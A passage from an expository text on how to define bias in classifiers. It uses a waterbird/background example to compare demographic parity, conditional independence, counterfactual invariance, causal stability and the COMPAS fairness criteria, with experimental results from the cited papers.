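Under the marginal definition, even the bird classifier is biased. It classifies 90% of the water images and 10% of the land images as waterbirds, because those are the proportions that show waterbirds. The table gives the gaps between water and land for all three classifiers. For each classifier, the gap given the label is the same for waterbirds and landbirds.

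| Classifier | Gap in share classed as waterbird | Same gap given the label | Gap in average probability | Same gap given the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.8 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Background | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The marginal gaps hardly distinguish the classifiers. In average probability, the background classifier and the perfect classifier have the same gap, and the mixed classifier has a slightly smaller one. Any classifier whose average probability on each background matches the share of waterbirds there will have a gap of 0.8, whether or not it responds to the bird. The gaps given the label separate the three classifiers as expected, provided they are computed from probabilities.

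The law of total probability shows why:

P(Ŷ | A = a) = Σ_y P(Ŷ | Y = y, A = a) P(Y = y | A = a).

The first factor describes how the classifier treats birds of one kind on one background, and the second describes the composition of the data. For the bird classifier, the first factor doesn't vary with the background, so the whole gap comes from the composition of the data. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same decomposition to pictures of women and men, with another feature of the picture in place of the label. If that feature is more common in pictures of one gender, a gap in a model's outputs may reflect the feature instead of gender.

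Replacing the gap with a more general measure of marginal dependence doesn't help. *Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon, De Moura Matos et al., 2024) uses the mutual information between the attribute and the model's output. For predicted classes on the bird data, this mutual information is 1 bit for the background classifier and still 0.53 bits for the bird classifier, because the kind of bird is correlated with the background.

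Forcing the marginal gap to zero on these data would also limit accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels the same share q of the images on each background "waterbird". It then makes at least 500 × |0.9 − q| mistakes on water and 500 × |0.1 − q| on land, for a total of at least 400. It can therefore label at most 600 images correctly, compared with 900 for the background classifier.

Under the alternative definition, a classifier is biased if the conditional independence f(X) ⟂ A | Y fails. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) lists both the marginal condition ("demographic parity") and the conditional one ("equalized odds" or "separation") as fairness criteria. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every image meets both conditions without being useful, so either condition only makes sense alongside a requirement that the classifier be accurate.

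### The best classifier may fail marginal independence

Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) turned the argument about the perfect classifier into a theorem in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*. In their model of the data, a signal S, such as the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, determines the label. The input X mixes S with the attribute A. In the training set, S also influences A because of how people collected the images. When the classifier is deployed, A is independent of S and the label.

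One of the paper's examples is a camera system that warns drivers of aquaplaning. Driving on flooded roads is dangerous, so engineers photograph it at a special facility, while they can photograph safe driving anywhere. The location therefore predicts the label in the training set but not on real roads. A preprint of the paper, *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data* (2021), adds a medical example. Dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to a skin lesion if they suspect it is malignant, so the scale predicts the diagnosis in their photographs.

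The published proof covers the linear case, with

A = α₁S + α₂N and Y = ζS.

Here N is noise independent of S, and α₁ measures how strongly the data collection ties the attribute to the signal. Reimers and colleagues assume that X contains enough information to recover S exactly. The best classifier, f\*, recovers S and outputs ζS, which is the label.

Its covariance with the attribute is

cov(f\*(X), A) = cov(ζS, α₁S + α₂N) = ζα₁Var(S),

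because S and N don't covary. This is zero only if the signal never varies, the label doesn't depend on the signal, or α₁ = 0, in which case the training set has no bias. Otherwise the best classifier fails marginal independence.

To condition on the label, the proof subtracts from f\*(X) and from A whatever a linear regression on Y would predict. The covariance of the remainders is

cov(f\*(X), A) − cov(f\*(X), Y) cov(A, Y) / Var(Y).

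Substituting the definitions gives

ζα₁Var(S) − [ζ²Var(S) × ζα₁Var(S)] / [ζ²Var(S)] = 0.

The best classifier therefore passes the conditional test. Reimers and colleagues infer that penalizing marginal dependence will tend to reduce accuracy. Because the data determine α₁, training can lower the penalty by weakening the link between the output and the signal.

The conclusion doesn't depend on linearity. Since f\*(X) equals Y, it is constant among examples with the same label, and a constant is independent of everything. This also fills a gap in the linear proof, because zero covariance doesn't imply independence in general. The theorem does require that the input determine the label without error. In the earlier example of birds hidden by fog, the classifier with the lowest training loss uses the background to decide doubtful cases, so its predictions are not independent of the background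 given the label. A classifier that used only the bird's visible shape would preserve conditional independence, as long as birds of one kind look alike on both backgrounds.

### Conditioning as a test of reliance

The conditional criterion came from earlier work on identifying which features a network uses, *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020). The paper starts from Reichenbach's common cause principle, by which two quantities are dependent only if one causes the other or something else causes both. A network computes its prediction after the image exists, so the prediction can't cause a feature of the image. In the paper's model, the only possible common cause is the true class. If a feature and the prediction are still dependent among images of the same class, the feature must influence the prediction.

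One demonstration of the test used 10,000 noisy images of either a box or a cross. Seven small patterns of pixels appeared in every box and in no cross, so any one of them was enough to tell the classes apart. The network had a single filter, so the pattern it detected could be seen directly. All seven patterns correlated almost perfectly with the network's output (r² of at least 0.978). Given the class, the output depended significantly only on the pattern in the filter, and the p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

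Results on real photographs are harder to interpret. On MS COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, one network's predictions depended, by this test, on an object's vertical position for 51 of 80 classes and on its horizontal position for only 10. The low horizontal count fits the network's training, which included images flipped left to right. But objects of the same class that stand lower in a picture may also be larger or have different surroundings, and the network could be responding to those features instead. A negative result can mislead too. With 120 photographs of two species of sparrow, the test detected no dependence on the size or colour of the markings that distinguish the species. The network may have used other features, or 120 photographs may have been too few to detect the effect.

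### Experiments with shapes, cats and dogs

In 2021, Reimers and colleagues used the criterion in training. They added a penalty for dependence between the attribute and the network's internal representation or output, and compared marginal and conditional versions of the penalty. Their first dataset contained tiny images of crosses and squares. In the training data, every cross was green and every square violet, but in the test data, shape and colour were independent. The network classified shape in one task and colour in the other. The table shows average test accuracy over 100 runs, in per cent, for three measures of dependence.

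| Penalty | Shape task, marginal | Shape task, conditional | Colour task, marginal | Colour task, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion | 74.4 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 86.8 |
| Maximum correlation | 75.7 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 86.7 |

With no penalty, accuracy was 81.9% for shape and 79.1% for colour. Conditioning on the label raised accuracy by at least 3.8 percentage points in all six comparisons. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the one with four earlier methods, because Reimers and colleagues tuned the settings of their own methods but took those specific to the earlier methods from the original papers. On shapes, the best earlier method was 6.9 points behind the worst conditional method. One earlier method also gave the label to the network that predicts the attribute, which makes it closer to the conditional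 criterion, but it did no better than the others.

It may seem odd that conditioning worked at all here, since Kavak and colleagues require every attribute value to occur with every label. It probably worked because the attribute was the average colour of the image after the researchers had added noise. The noise made some crosses slightly greener than others, and the penalty could discourage the network from responding to these differences. The researchers tuned on a validation set without the bias, which someone with only biased data wouldn't have.

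The conditional penalty also failed to produce the intended independence. In the preprint, Reimers and colleagues tested the trained networks on the unbiased test set. On the shape task, none of the 300 runs with a conditional penalty passed any of three independence tests. On the colour task, nearly all the runs with a conditional penalty passed, but so did nearly all the networks trained without a penalty.

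The second dataset had photographs of cats and dogs with dark or light fur. The researchers made eleven training sets of about 2,500 images, in which p% of the dogs were dark and p% of the cats were light, and trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network of the time, from scratch. These are some of the accuracies on the unbiased test set, averaged over three runs:

| p | No penalty | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
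|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| 10% | 80.0 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| 30% | 85.2 | 83.4 | 86.3 |
| 50% | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| 70% | 84.4 | 83.5 | 85.9 |
| 90% | 77.3 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| 100% | 61.2 | 60.6 | 61.6 |

No method did well at 0% and 100%, where fur colour and species coincide. The attribute had only two values, so in these cases it did not vary within a class and the penalty had nothing to use. In all eight training sets with a partial bias, the conditional penalty beat the marginal one, by 1.2 to 4.2 points. Compared with no penalty, it gained at most 1.8 points, and at 60% it was a point worse. The results therefore support choosing a conditional penalty over a marginal one, but give only modest support for using a penalty at all. They also come from small networks with little training data, and may not apply well to the much larger pretrained models now in use.

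### When the label really depends on the attribute

The theorem assumes that the attribute and label are independent once the classifier is in use. Reimers and colleagues show that this is false for a system that predicts absence from work and should ignore pregnancy. The attribute is sex, which affects absence in the workplace as well as in the training data.

Suppose that 20% of women and 10% of men will take a long absence. A perfect predictor flags exactly these people, so it has a marginal gap of 0.1 and no gap given the label. It is unbiased by the conditional definition, even though it penalizes women for pregnancy, which the system was supposed to avoid. Marginal independence would rule out this predictor, but any predictor that satisfied it would have to make errors, such as flagging men who will not be absent. It may be better to change the label to absence for reasons other than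 pregnancy, and then ask which kind of independence is appropriate.

Nahon and colleagues use a quantity they call a task's biasedness to measure how much solving the task requires the attribute. In their model, removing the attribute's influence improves performance when biasedness is low and harms it when biasedness is high. They assume that the attribute causes all errors, so the model illustrates the trade-off but can't be used to predict its size in a real system.

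Conditional independence also differs from not using the attribute. In the first synthetic dataset from Li and colleagues, the classifier ignored the attribute but made errors only in the minority group, so its predictions depended on the attribute given the label. A classifier that used the attribute to shift the cut-off by one unit could classify both groups correctly and so satisfy conditional independence. The first classifier "relies" on the attribute only if influence through the useful feature counts as reliance.

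This ambiguity helps explain why researchers classify the same condition differently. When the output is a predicted class, conditional independence means that error rates are equal across the values of the attribute. Li and colleagues therefore classify it under Type I bias, which concerns performance. They consider differences in error rates unsuitable for measuring Type II bias because they ignore how strongly the label and attribute were associated in training. Reimers and colleagues instead use conditional independence to test whether the network uses the attribute. Kavak and colleagues, who take a similar view, proved that under certain assumptions about how the label and attribute produce the input, conditional independence is enough to remove the attribute's unwanted influence, whether the association came from confounding, selection or mediation. The bird classifier satisfies conditional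 independence, yet it has a gap of 0.8 by the formula for Type II bias.

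## Would the prediction change if the attribute were different?

Conditional independence compares groups of examples, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Another family of definitions compares each example with an altered version of itself. For example, a bank's refusal to lend to a woman is biased under such a definition if the bank would have lent to her had she been a man. This is difficult to apply because we have to decide what else about her would have been different.

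### Changing only the protected features

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines bias for classifiers that take yes-or-no features and output yes or no. A decision is biased if changing one or more protected features, and nothing else, can reverse it. A classifier is biased if it makes a biased decision on at least one possible input.

One of their examples is a college that admits applicants with good grades who also meet at least one of three conditions, which are passing the entrance exam, being male, and coming from a rich town. Sex and home town are protected features. Bob has good grades, failed the exam and comes from a rich town, so the college admits him. It would still admit him if he were a woman, or if he came from a poorer town. But it would reject a woman from a poorer town with the same grades and exam result, so the decision on Bob is biased.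 A test that changed only one protected feature at a time would miss this bias.

A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a minimal set of the applicant's features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Bob has two sufficient reasons. One is that he has good grades and is male, and the other is that he has good grades and comes from a rich home town. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons includes a protected feature. If one reason has no protected feature, it still holds after any change to the protected features, so the decision can't change. Conversely, if no such change reverses the decision, the unprotected features guarantee it by themselves, and some minimal subset of them is a sufficient reason with no protected feature.

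An unbiased decision can also reveal a biased classifier. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. The college would admit her whatever her sex and home town, because her grades and exam result are a sufficient reason. But her grades and home town are also a sufficient reason, and by a second theorem, a classifier is biased exactly when some decision has a sufficient reason that includes a protected feature. Here, whether the college admits a woman with good grades who failed the exam depends on her home town.

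The definition misses proxies because it holds all the unprotected features fixed. Another classifier in the paper admits anyone who passed the exam and also has good grades, work experience or a previous application. No protected feature appears in this rule, so none of its decisions is biased under the definition. Yet if people from rich towns can more easily afford to apply twice, coming from a rich town improves their chances. An analyst could declare the proxy protected too, and Darwiche and Hirth give zip code as an example of a protected feature. But the analyst would have to know the proxies in advance, which is hardly possible for a photograph or a retinal scan.

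### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues instead let everything that the attribute affects change with it. A classifier is *counterfactually invariant* to A if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′))

with probability one, for all values a and a′. As before, X(a) is the input that would have arisen if the attribute had been a. When the attribute is protected, this condition is equivalent to what fairness researchers call counterfactual fairness.

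Suppose we paste each of the 1,000 birds onto both backgrounds. The bird classifier gives both versions the same output, so it is invariant. The background classifier's output changes between 0.9 and 0.1, and the mixed classifier's probability of "waterbird" is 0.35 lower on land, so neither is invariant.

To find out what an invariant classifier can use, Veitch and colleagues split the input into three parts by their causal relation to the attribute and the label. In natural photographs of birds, the parts might be these:

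| Part of the input | Does the background affect it? | Does the species affect it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_A^⊥ | No | Yes | Shape of the bill |
| X_Y^⊥ | Yes | No | Waves or trees |
| X_{A∧Y} | Yes | Yes | Visible webbed feet |

When the input affects the label, as with reviews and helpfulness votes, the input is also split by whether each part affects the label. The parts needn't be separate pixels or words. A classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on X_A^⊥. Veitch and colleagues prove that X_A^⊥ is well defined when the attribute is discrete.

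This definition covers proxies that the attribute affects, but not those only correlated with it. Suppose photographers on the coast use cameras that print the date in the corner. Changing the background would not remove the date, so a classifier that relied on the date could still be invariant to the background.

### Which independence does invariance imply?

Nobody can check invariance directly on ordinary photographs, because each photograph exists with only one value of the attribute. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive consequences of invariance that can be tested on observed data. An invariant classifier uses only X_A^⊥, the part of the input that the attribute does not affect. If X_A^⊥ is independent of the attribute, either marginally or given the label, then the classifier's output is independent of it in the same sense.

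Two rules about causal graphs show which independence holds. Association passes through a common cause or an intermediate variable unless we condition on that variable, but it passes through a common effect only if we condition on it. The second rule explains why the two unrelated conditions in the hospital example are associated.

For anti-causal prediction, the species affects the shape of the bill. The background is connected to the bill only through the species, whether the link between background and species comes from confounding or from selection:

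A – Y → X_A^⊥.

An invariant classifier generally does not satisfy marginal independence, f(X) ⟂ A, because the bill indicates the species and the species predicts the background. Conditioning on the species blocks this path, so the classifier does satisfy f(X) ⟂ A | Y.

Now consider predicting helpfulness votes from a review's text, where the attribute is sentiment and a common cause U, such as how upbeat the customers are, affects both sentiment and votes:

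X_A^⊥ → Y ← U → A.

The votes are a common effect of the text and U, so the path is already blocked, and an invariant classifier satisfies f(X) ⟂ A. Conditioning on the votes would open the path. For example, if an uninformative review has many votes, upbeat customers are probably the reason, so the review is more likely to be positive. An invariant classifier will therefore generally violate conditional independence. The earlier argument for conditioning on the label doesn't apply here because it requires the input to determine the label without error, and the votes also depend on U.

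The third case is causal prediction with selection, where both the label and the attribute affect whether a review enters the dataset, S:

X_A^⊥ → Y → S ← A.

Every review in the dataset has passed the selection, so the path is open at S. Conditioning on the label blocks it, which again gives f(X) ⟂ A | Y. This holds only if there is no confounding and the association is purely spurious in the sense defined earlier. If the association is not purely spurious, sentiment may also affect the votes through X_{A∧Y}, for example by making reviews more detailed. The votes would then be a common effect of X_A^⊥ and sentiment, and conditioning on them would open another path.

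All three results assume that nothing else connects X_A^⊥ to the attribute. The printed dates violate this assumption because the photographer's location affects both the date and the background. A classifier that used the dates would be invariant but would fail conditional independence. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards more information than necessary in such cases. Their review example may be such a case, since the kind of product presumably affects both a review's vocabulary and its sentiment.

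### Independence without invariance

A classifier can satisfy the implied independence, f(X) ⟂ A | Y, without being invariant. Suppose each bird image has a serial number, and half the numbers in each of the four groups are even. A *serial-number classifier* gives the true class a probability of 0.95 if the image shows water and has an even number, or shows land and has an odd number. Otherwise, it gives the true class 0.60. Half of each group gets 0.95 and half gets 0.60, so the independence holds exactly, and the classifier labels all 1,000 images correctly. Yet changing the background of any image changes the true class's probability by 0.35.

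Conditional independence fails to detect this because it compares distributions, and changes to individual predictions can cancel out in a distribution. Veitch and colleagues also point out that the data may omit a common cause of the attribute and the input, or lack some values of the attribute. For example, an independence test on photographs of water and land can't show what a classifier would do with snow.

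Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove a stronger negative result: no set of independences puts a lower limit on how often a prediction stays the same when the attribute changes. Their argument starts with the case of two backgrounds and two predicted classes, where each image has one of four patterns: always "waterbird", always "landbird", "waterbird" only on water, or "waterbird" only on land. Suppose the classifier predicts "waterbird" for half of the images on each background. This happens if half of the images always get "waterbird" and half always get "landbird", so that no prediction depends on the background. It also happens if half get "waterbird" only on water and half only on land, so that every prediction depends on the background. Mixtures of the four patterns can produce the same observed data with any degree of invariance in between.

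The proportions of the predictions can limit how many decisions would change with the attribute, even though independence alone can't. By the same calculation, if a classifier flags 10% of examples at each value of the attribute, changing the attribute can reverse at most 20% of its decisions, made up of the 10% it flags now and another 10% it would flag instead. Independence is therefore more reassuring for rare predictions than the theorem may suggest.

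Fawkes and Evans also show that when all variables are discrete, in almost every causal model a function is invariant only if it uses no variable that the attribute affects. If the attribute affects every variable, only a constant output is invariant. The exceptions require an exact coincidence. For example, if the attribute adds either 0 or 2 to a number, it never changes whether the number is odd or even, so a classifier may use that property.

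"Almost every" here means that if we picked the probabilities in the model at random from a continuous range, we would have no chance of picking an exception. Real inputs are not random in this way. A change of light affects nearly every pixel of a photograph, yet the outline of a bill remains recognisable. The theorem also concerns exact invariance, so it doesn't show that approximate invariance is rare.

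In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) nevertheless find that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group fairness criterion in three settings, with a different criterion in each. Given the results of Fawkes and Evans, these equivalences must depend on causal assumptions about the settings, and the independences themselves can't confirm those assumptions.

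### What invariance gains and what it discards

Counterfactual invariance can help when the association between label and attribute changes. Veitch and colleagues compare distributions that have the same causal graph and the same proportion of each label but differ in their confounding or selection. In the anti-causal case, they prove that the invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss in training also has the lowest expected loss of all invariant classifiers in the new distribution. The same result holds for causal prediction only under further conditions. For example, if there is confounding, the association must be purely spurious, and the effects of X_A^⊥ and the confounder on the label must add without interacting.

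Part of the benefit needs only independence. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which describes a software library for data from changing sources, writes the distribution of predictions under f(X) ⟂ A | Y as

P(f(X) = ŷ) = Σ_y P(f(X) = ŷ | Y = y) P(Y = y).

This formula doesn't include the association between label and attribute. If the label and attribute produce the input in the same way everywhere, the right-hand side stays the same however often they occur together. The serial-number classifier has this advantage too, as long as half the serial numbers in each group remain even.

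The best invariant classifier may be worse than one that isn't invariant. Suppose the only visible clue is whether an image shows webbed feet, which appear only when a waterbird is on land. The background affects this clue, so an invariant classifier must ignore it and, with equal numbers of each kind of bird, output 0.5 every time. A classifier that outputs 1 when it sees webbed feet and 0.5 otherwise never has a higher loss, however the backgrounds are distributed. This example adapts a counterexample by Veitch and colleagues. They also prove that, under the conditions of the previous theorem, the best invariant classifier has the lowest worst-case loss if the association is purely spurious and every attribute value in the data occurs with more than one label.

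### Experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

Since independence doesn't guarantee invariance, Veitch and colleagues tested whether encouraging independence in training makes predictions less sensitive to the attribute. They trained the language model BERT with penalties of varying strength on either marginal or conditional dependence.

The first experiment used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with the star rating as the label. The attribute was a coin toss that determined whether "the" and "and" received the suffix "xxxxx" or "yyyyy". The researchers then sampled the reviews so that the suffix predicted the rating in 70% of them, which left 13,315 for training. Swapping the suffixes produced an exact counterfactual for every review. People write a review to explain their rating, so this is anti-causal prediction, and the conditional penalty should work better.

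With the conditional penalty, swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8% for the best marginal penalty. On the 3,699 test reviews, that would be about 52 changes compared with 104. A strong marginal penalty could also make the probabilities insensitive to the suffix, but only with very low accuracy. Because both of the best flip rates are low, this experiment is stronger evidence that either penalty can help than that choosing the wrong one does harm.

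The second experiment used sentiment as the attribute, with star rating as a proxy, and compared two tasks. Predicting whether readers found a review helpful is causal, whereas predicting whether the product is tagged "Clothing" is anti-causal, because the product affects the text. The researchers created the association by using different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews in the helpfulness task, and by selecting a subset of the reviews in the category task.

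They then swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure reduced this change. On the anti-causal data, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the adjectives than no penalty did. This is better evidence that the causal structure matters, although swapping adjectives is a crude way to change the sentiment of a review.

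The matching penalty also helped when the researchers varied the association between sentiment and label in the test data. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the association reversed, and on the helpfulness task it fell below chance. With the matching penalty, accuracy was higher on the shifted data but somewhat lower on data like the training set, where the model could no longer exploit the association.

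The last test used MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "not" often accompany contradictions. The annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so prediction is anti-causal. Veitch and colleagues measured accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the model did worst. The conditional penalty greatly raised this worst-group accuracy and only slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, so its worst-group accuracy was zero. This test supports the choice of penalty but doesn't measure invariance, because it never changes the negation in a sentence.

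### Can an edited input stand in for a counterfactual?

Changing an attribute in a text also changes the wording, and a model may react to the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender unchanged, it gave a different answer on 14.1%. The difference, about seven questions, is not statistically significant.

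If we take the edited questions as true counterfactuals, the model fails counterfactual invariance whatever the reason for the changes. The comparison shows that the flip rate alone is poor evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender. But it doesn't rule out gender bias, because changes after a gender swap might all go in one direction while changes after a paraphrase go both ways. The paper therefore tests the direction of the changes as well as their size. In its reanalysis of an earlier study of medical decisions against matched paraphrases, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. But it found a clear directional gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from their biographies.

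This problem affects the adjective swaps in the Amazon experiment, which had no paraphrases for comparison. A penalty might have made BERT less sensitive to edits in general. The suffix experiment is safer because the suffix was the attribute, so editing it changed nothing else.

Two open-ended answers can differ in wording and still give the same advice. So in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) require only that the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone have approximately the same distribution for two prompts that differ in race or gender. They know of no general way to extract these properties from text, so in training they compare the answers' scores from a reward model, which predicts human preferences. Equal average scores are a weaker condition, since a model could give men and women different advice of equal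 quality.

Demir and colleagues labelled each of their roughly 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether race or gender should affect the answer, because sometimes it should, as with a question about a screening test that only women need. They found that standard reinforcement learning improved the answers overall but widened the gaps in quality between demographic groups.

### Causal stability

Conditional independence may not keep individual predictions the same when an attribute changes, but Kavak and colleagues show that it can guarantee a weaker property, which they call *causal stability*. In their model, the label affects the input, and there are two kinds of unwanted attributes, together called A. The label affects the mediators, W, such as the tube in a chest X-ray. The other attributes, Z, are associated with the label through confounding or selection, such as age in the Alzheimer's example.

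The starting point is the total variation,

TV = P(ŷ | y₁) − P(ŷ | y₀),

which measures how much the predictions differ between two labels. Let y₀ be "landbird" and y₁ "waterbird", and consider four averages of the predicted probability of "waterbird":

- q₀ is the average for the landbirds as they are.
- q₁ is the average if the landbirds had been waterbirds but had kept their mediators.
- q₂ is the average if they had been waterbirds and the mediators had changed accordingly.
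- q₃ is the average for the actual waterbirds.

The total variation is q₃ − q₀, and it splits into three effects:

TV = (q₁ − q₀) − (q₁ − q₂) − (q₂ − q₃).

The first bracket is the stable effect, which reaches the prediction through the bird itself. The second is the indirect effect, which passes through the mediators. The third is the spurious effect, which arises because waterbirds and landbirds differ in Z. The table gives the result for the bird data under the assumption that the background is a mediator because waterbirds go to water.

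| Classifier | Total variation | Stable effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.83 | 0.55 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Background | 0.64 | 0 | −0.64 | 0 |

For the mixed classifier, about a third of the difference between waterbirds and landbirds comes from the background. If the association between bird type and background came instead from where the photographers worked, changing a landbird into a waterbird would not change the background. The −0.28 and −0.64 would then be spurious effects, and the indirect effects would be zero.

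A classifier is causally stable if its spurious and indirect effects are both zero for every combination of label and attributes. Kavak and colleagues prove that f(X) ⟂ A | Y is enough for causal stability. The spurious effect is q₂ − q₃. Both terms are averages for waterbirds, but q₂ uses the landbirds' mix of Z and q₃ uses the waterbirds' own. For a given z, both have the same distribution of predictions, P(ŷ | y₁, z). Conditional independence makes this equal to P(ŷ | y₁) for every z, so the mix makes no difference and q₂ = q₃. A similar argument for the mediators gives q₁ = q₂.

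The same condition therefore covers confounding, selection and mediation, but only for anti-causal prediction. Because a constant output is also stable, Kavak and colleagues combine the condition with maximum-likelihood training and prove that the resulting predictor has the largest possible stable effect.

The theorem is compatible with the negative results above because causal stability concerns distributions. The serial-number classifier is causally stable because q₁, q₂ and q₃ are all 0.775, even though changing the background alters its output for every bird. Fawkes and Evans prove a matching result: if conditioning on some variables removes all non-causal association between the attribute and the prediction, the two are independent given those variables exactly when changing the attribute leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged. In such cases, conditional independence is enough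 to show that average behaviour would stay the same under a changed attribute, but not that a particular patient's diagnosis would.

### When the assumptions fail

The theorem requires overlap, meaning that every value of the attribute occurs with every label. If the 100 birds in the minority groups are missing from the data, the background never varies among birds of one kind. Any classifier whose output depends only on the kind of bird and the background, including the background classifier, then passes the conditional test. The proof fails in this case because it uses P(ŷ | y₁, z) for waterbirds on land, which the data don't contain. For worst-case loss, Veitch and colleagues require only that each attribute value occur with at least two labels, which is the same as overlap when there are two labels and weaker when there are more.

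Kavak and colleagues also assume that there are no unobserved confounders. If the scanner model affects both the images and which patients are in the dataset, but nobody recorded it, a network's predictions can be independent of age and still depend on the scanner. According to the paper, the best available approximation is then to make the predictions independent of the observed attributes given the label, unless the input contains suitable proxies for the unobserved attributes, in which case other causal methods exist.

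One test used computer-generated images of simple shapes, which could be redrawn in another place to produce true counterfactuals. The task was to tell large shapes from small ones, and the unwanted attributes were the shape's horizontal and vertical positions. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to both. A network trained with a conditional penalty on both positions was almost insensitive to them. A third network, penalised only for its dependence on horizontal position, was much less sensitive to both than the ordinary network, though some sensitivity remained. The improvement for vertical position, which was not penalised, may be specific to this dataset. If the two positions were correlated, discouraging the use of one would also discourage the use of the other. The same might not happen with an unrecorded scanner and age, which need not be correlated.

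## How do fairness criteria define bias?

Fairness researchers ask whether a classifier treats people differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. They define a group as everyone who shares one value of that attribute. If the attribute is the background, the 1,000 bird images form two groups of 500, one with water and one with land.

A dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, shows how the criteria can conflict. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica called the score biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that about the same share of black and white defendants with a high-risk label reoffended. Both claims hold in the court records that Chouldechova analysed in *Fair prediction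 with disparate impact* (2017).

### Group criteria as independence statements

| Criterion | Independence statement | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Ŷ ⟂ A | Share of people with a positive prediction |
| Equalized odds | Ŷ ⟂ A given Y | True positive rate and false positive rate |
| Equal opportunity | Ŷ ⟂ A given Y = 1 | True positive rate |
| Predictive parity | Y ⟂ A given Ŷ = 1 | Share of positive predictions that are correct |
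| Sufficiency | Y ⟂ A given f(X) | Share of positive labels at each score |

Violating demographic parity, which is marginal independence, is Type II bias in Li and colleagues' terms, and violating equalized odds, which is conditional independence, is Type I bias. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity. Predictive parity and sufficiency instead condition on the prediction and compare the true labels. ProPublica complained that COMPAS violated equalized odds, and Northpointe defended COMPAS on the grounds that it satisfied predictive parity.

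Calibration by group is slightly stronger than sufficiency. It requires that

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s, A = a) = s

for every score s and group a, so a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance in every group. If people with a score of 0.7 reoffend 60% of the time in both groups, the score is sufficient but not calibrated, and replacing 0.7 with 0.6 fixes it. *Classification* proves that such a relabelling always works.

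A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity after thresholding. Suppose the people above the threshold all score 0.6 in one group, while in another group half of them score 0.6 and half score 0.9. Then 60% of the positive predictions are correct in the first group and 75% in the second.

A hiring process can also satisfy demographic parity and still be obviously unfair. *Classification* describes a company that hires the same share of applicants from two groups but selects carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen employees will perform worse on average, which gives their group a bad track record. This process violates equal opportunity because qualified applicants from that group are less likely to be hired.

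Opposite biases can cancel too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes models that favour a group through one feature and penalise it through another, leaving the overall rates equal. The thesis proposes training a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from each feature's contribution to the model's predictions. Accurate predictions would show that the model treats the groups differently. However, on the bird data, this test would flag even the perfect bird classifier. The bill contributes differently for waterbirds and landbirds, and 90% of the waterbirds are on water, so the contributions predict the background.

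### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from pairs of people instead of groups. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is individually fair if

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

for every pair x and x′. Here d measures how different two people are for the purposes of the task, and D measures how different their outcome distributions are. With two outcomes, D can be the difference in the probability of a positive outcome.

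Let d be 0 between two images of the same kind of bird and 1 otherwise. The bird classifier is then individually fair, but the mixed classifier is not, because its scores for waterbirds on water and on land differ by 0.35 at a distance of 0. The background classifier also fails, with a difference of 0.8. All three would pass under a metric that treated birds on different backgrounds as far apart, so d alone determines which differences count as relevant. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying access to a suitable metric is one of the hardest parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be open to public discussion.

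Individual fairness implies demographic parity only if the groups are similar. Dwork and colleagues measure how similar they are with the earthmover distance, the smallest average distance that one group's members must move for the group to match the other. In the bird example, 80% of the water images would have to change from waterbirds to landbirds to match the land images' mix of birds. The distance is therefore 0.8, which is also the bird classifier's gap in demographic parity.

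### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with the same person under another value of the protected attribute. A predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

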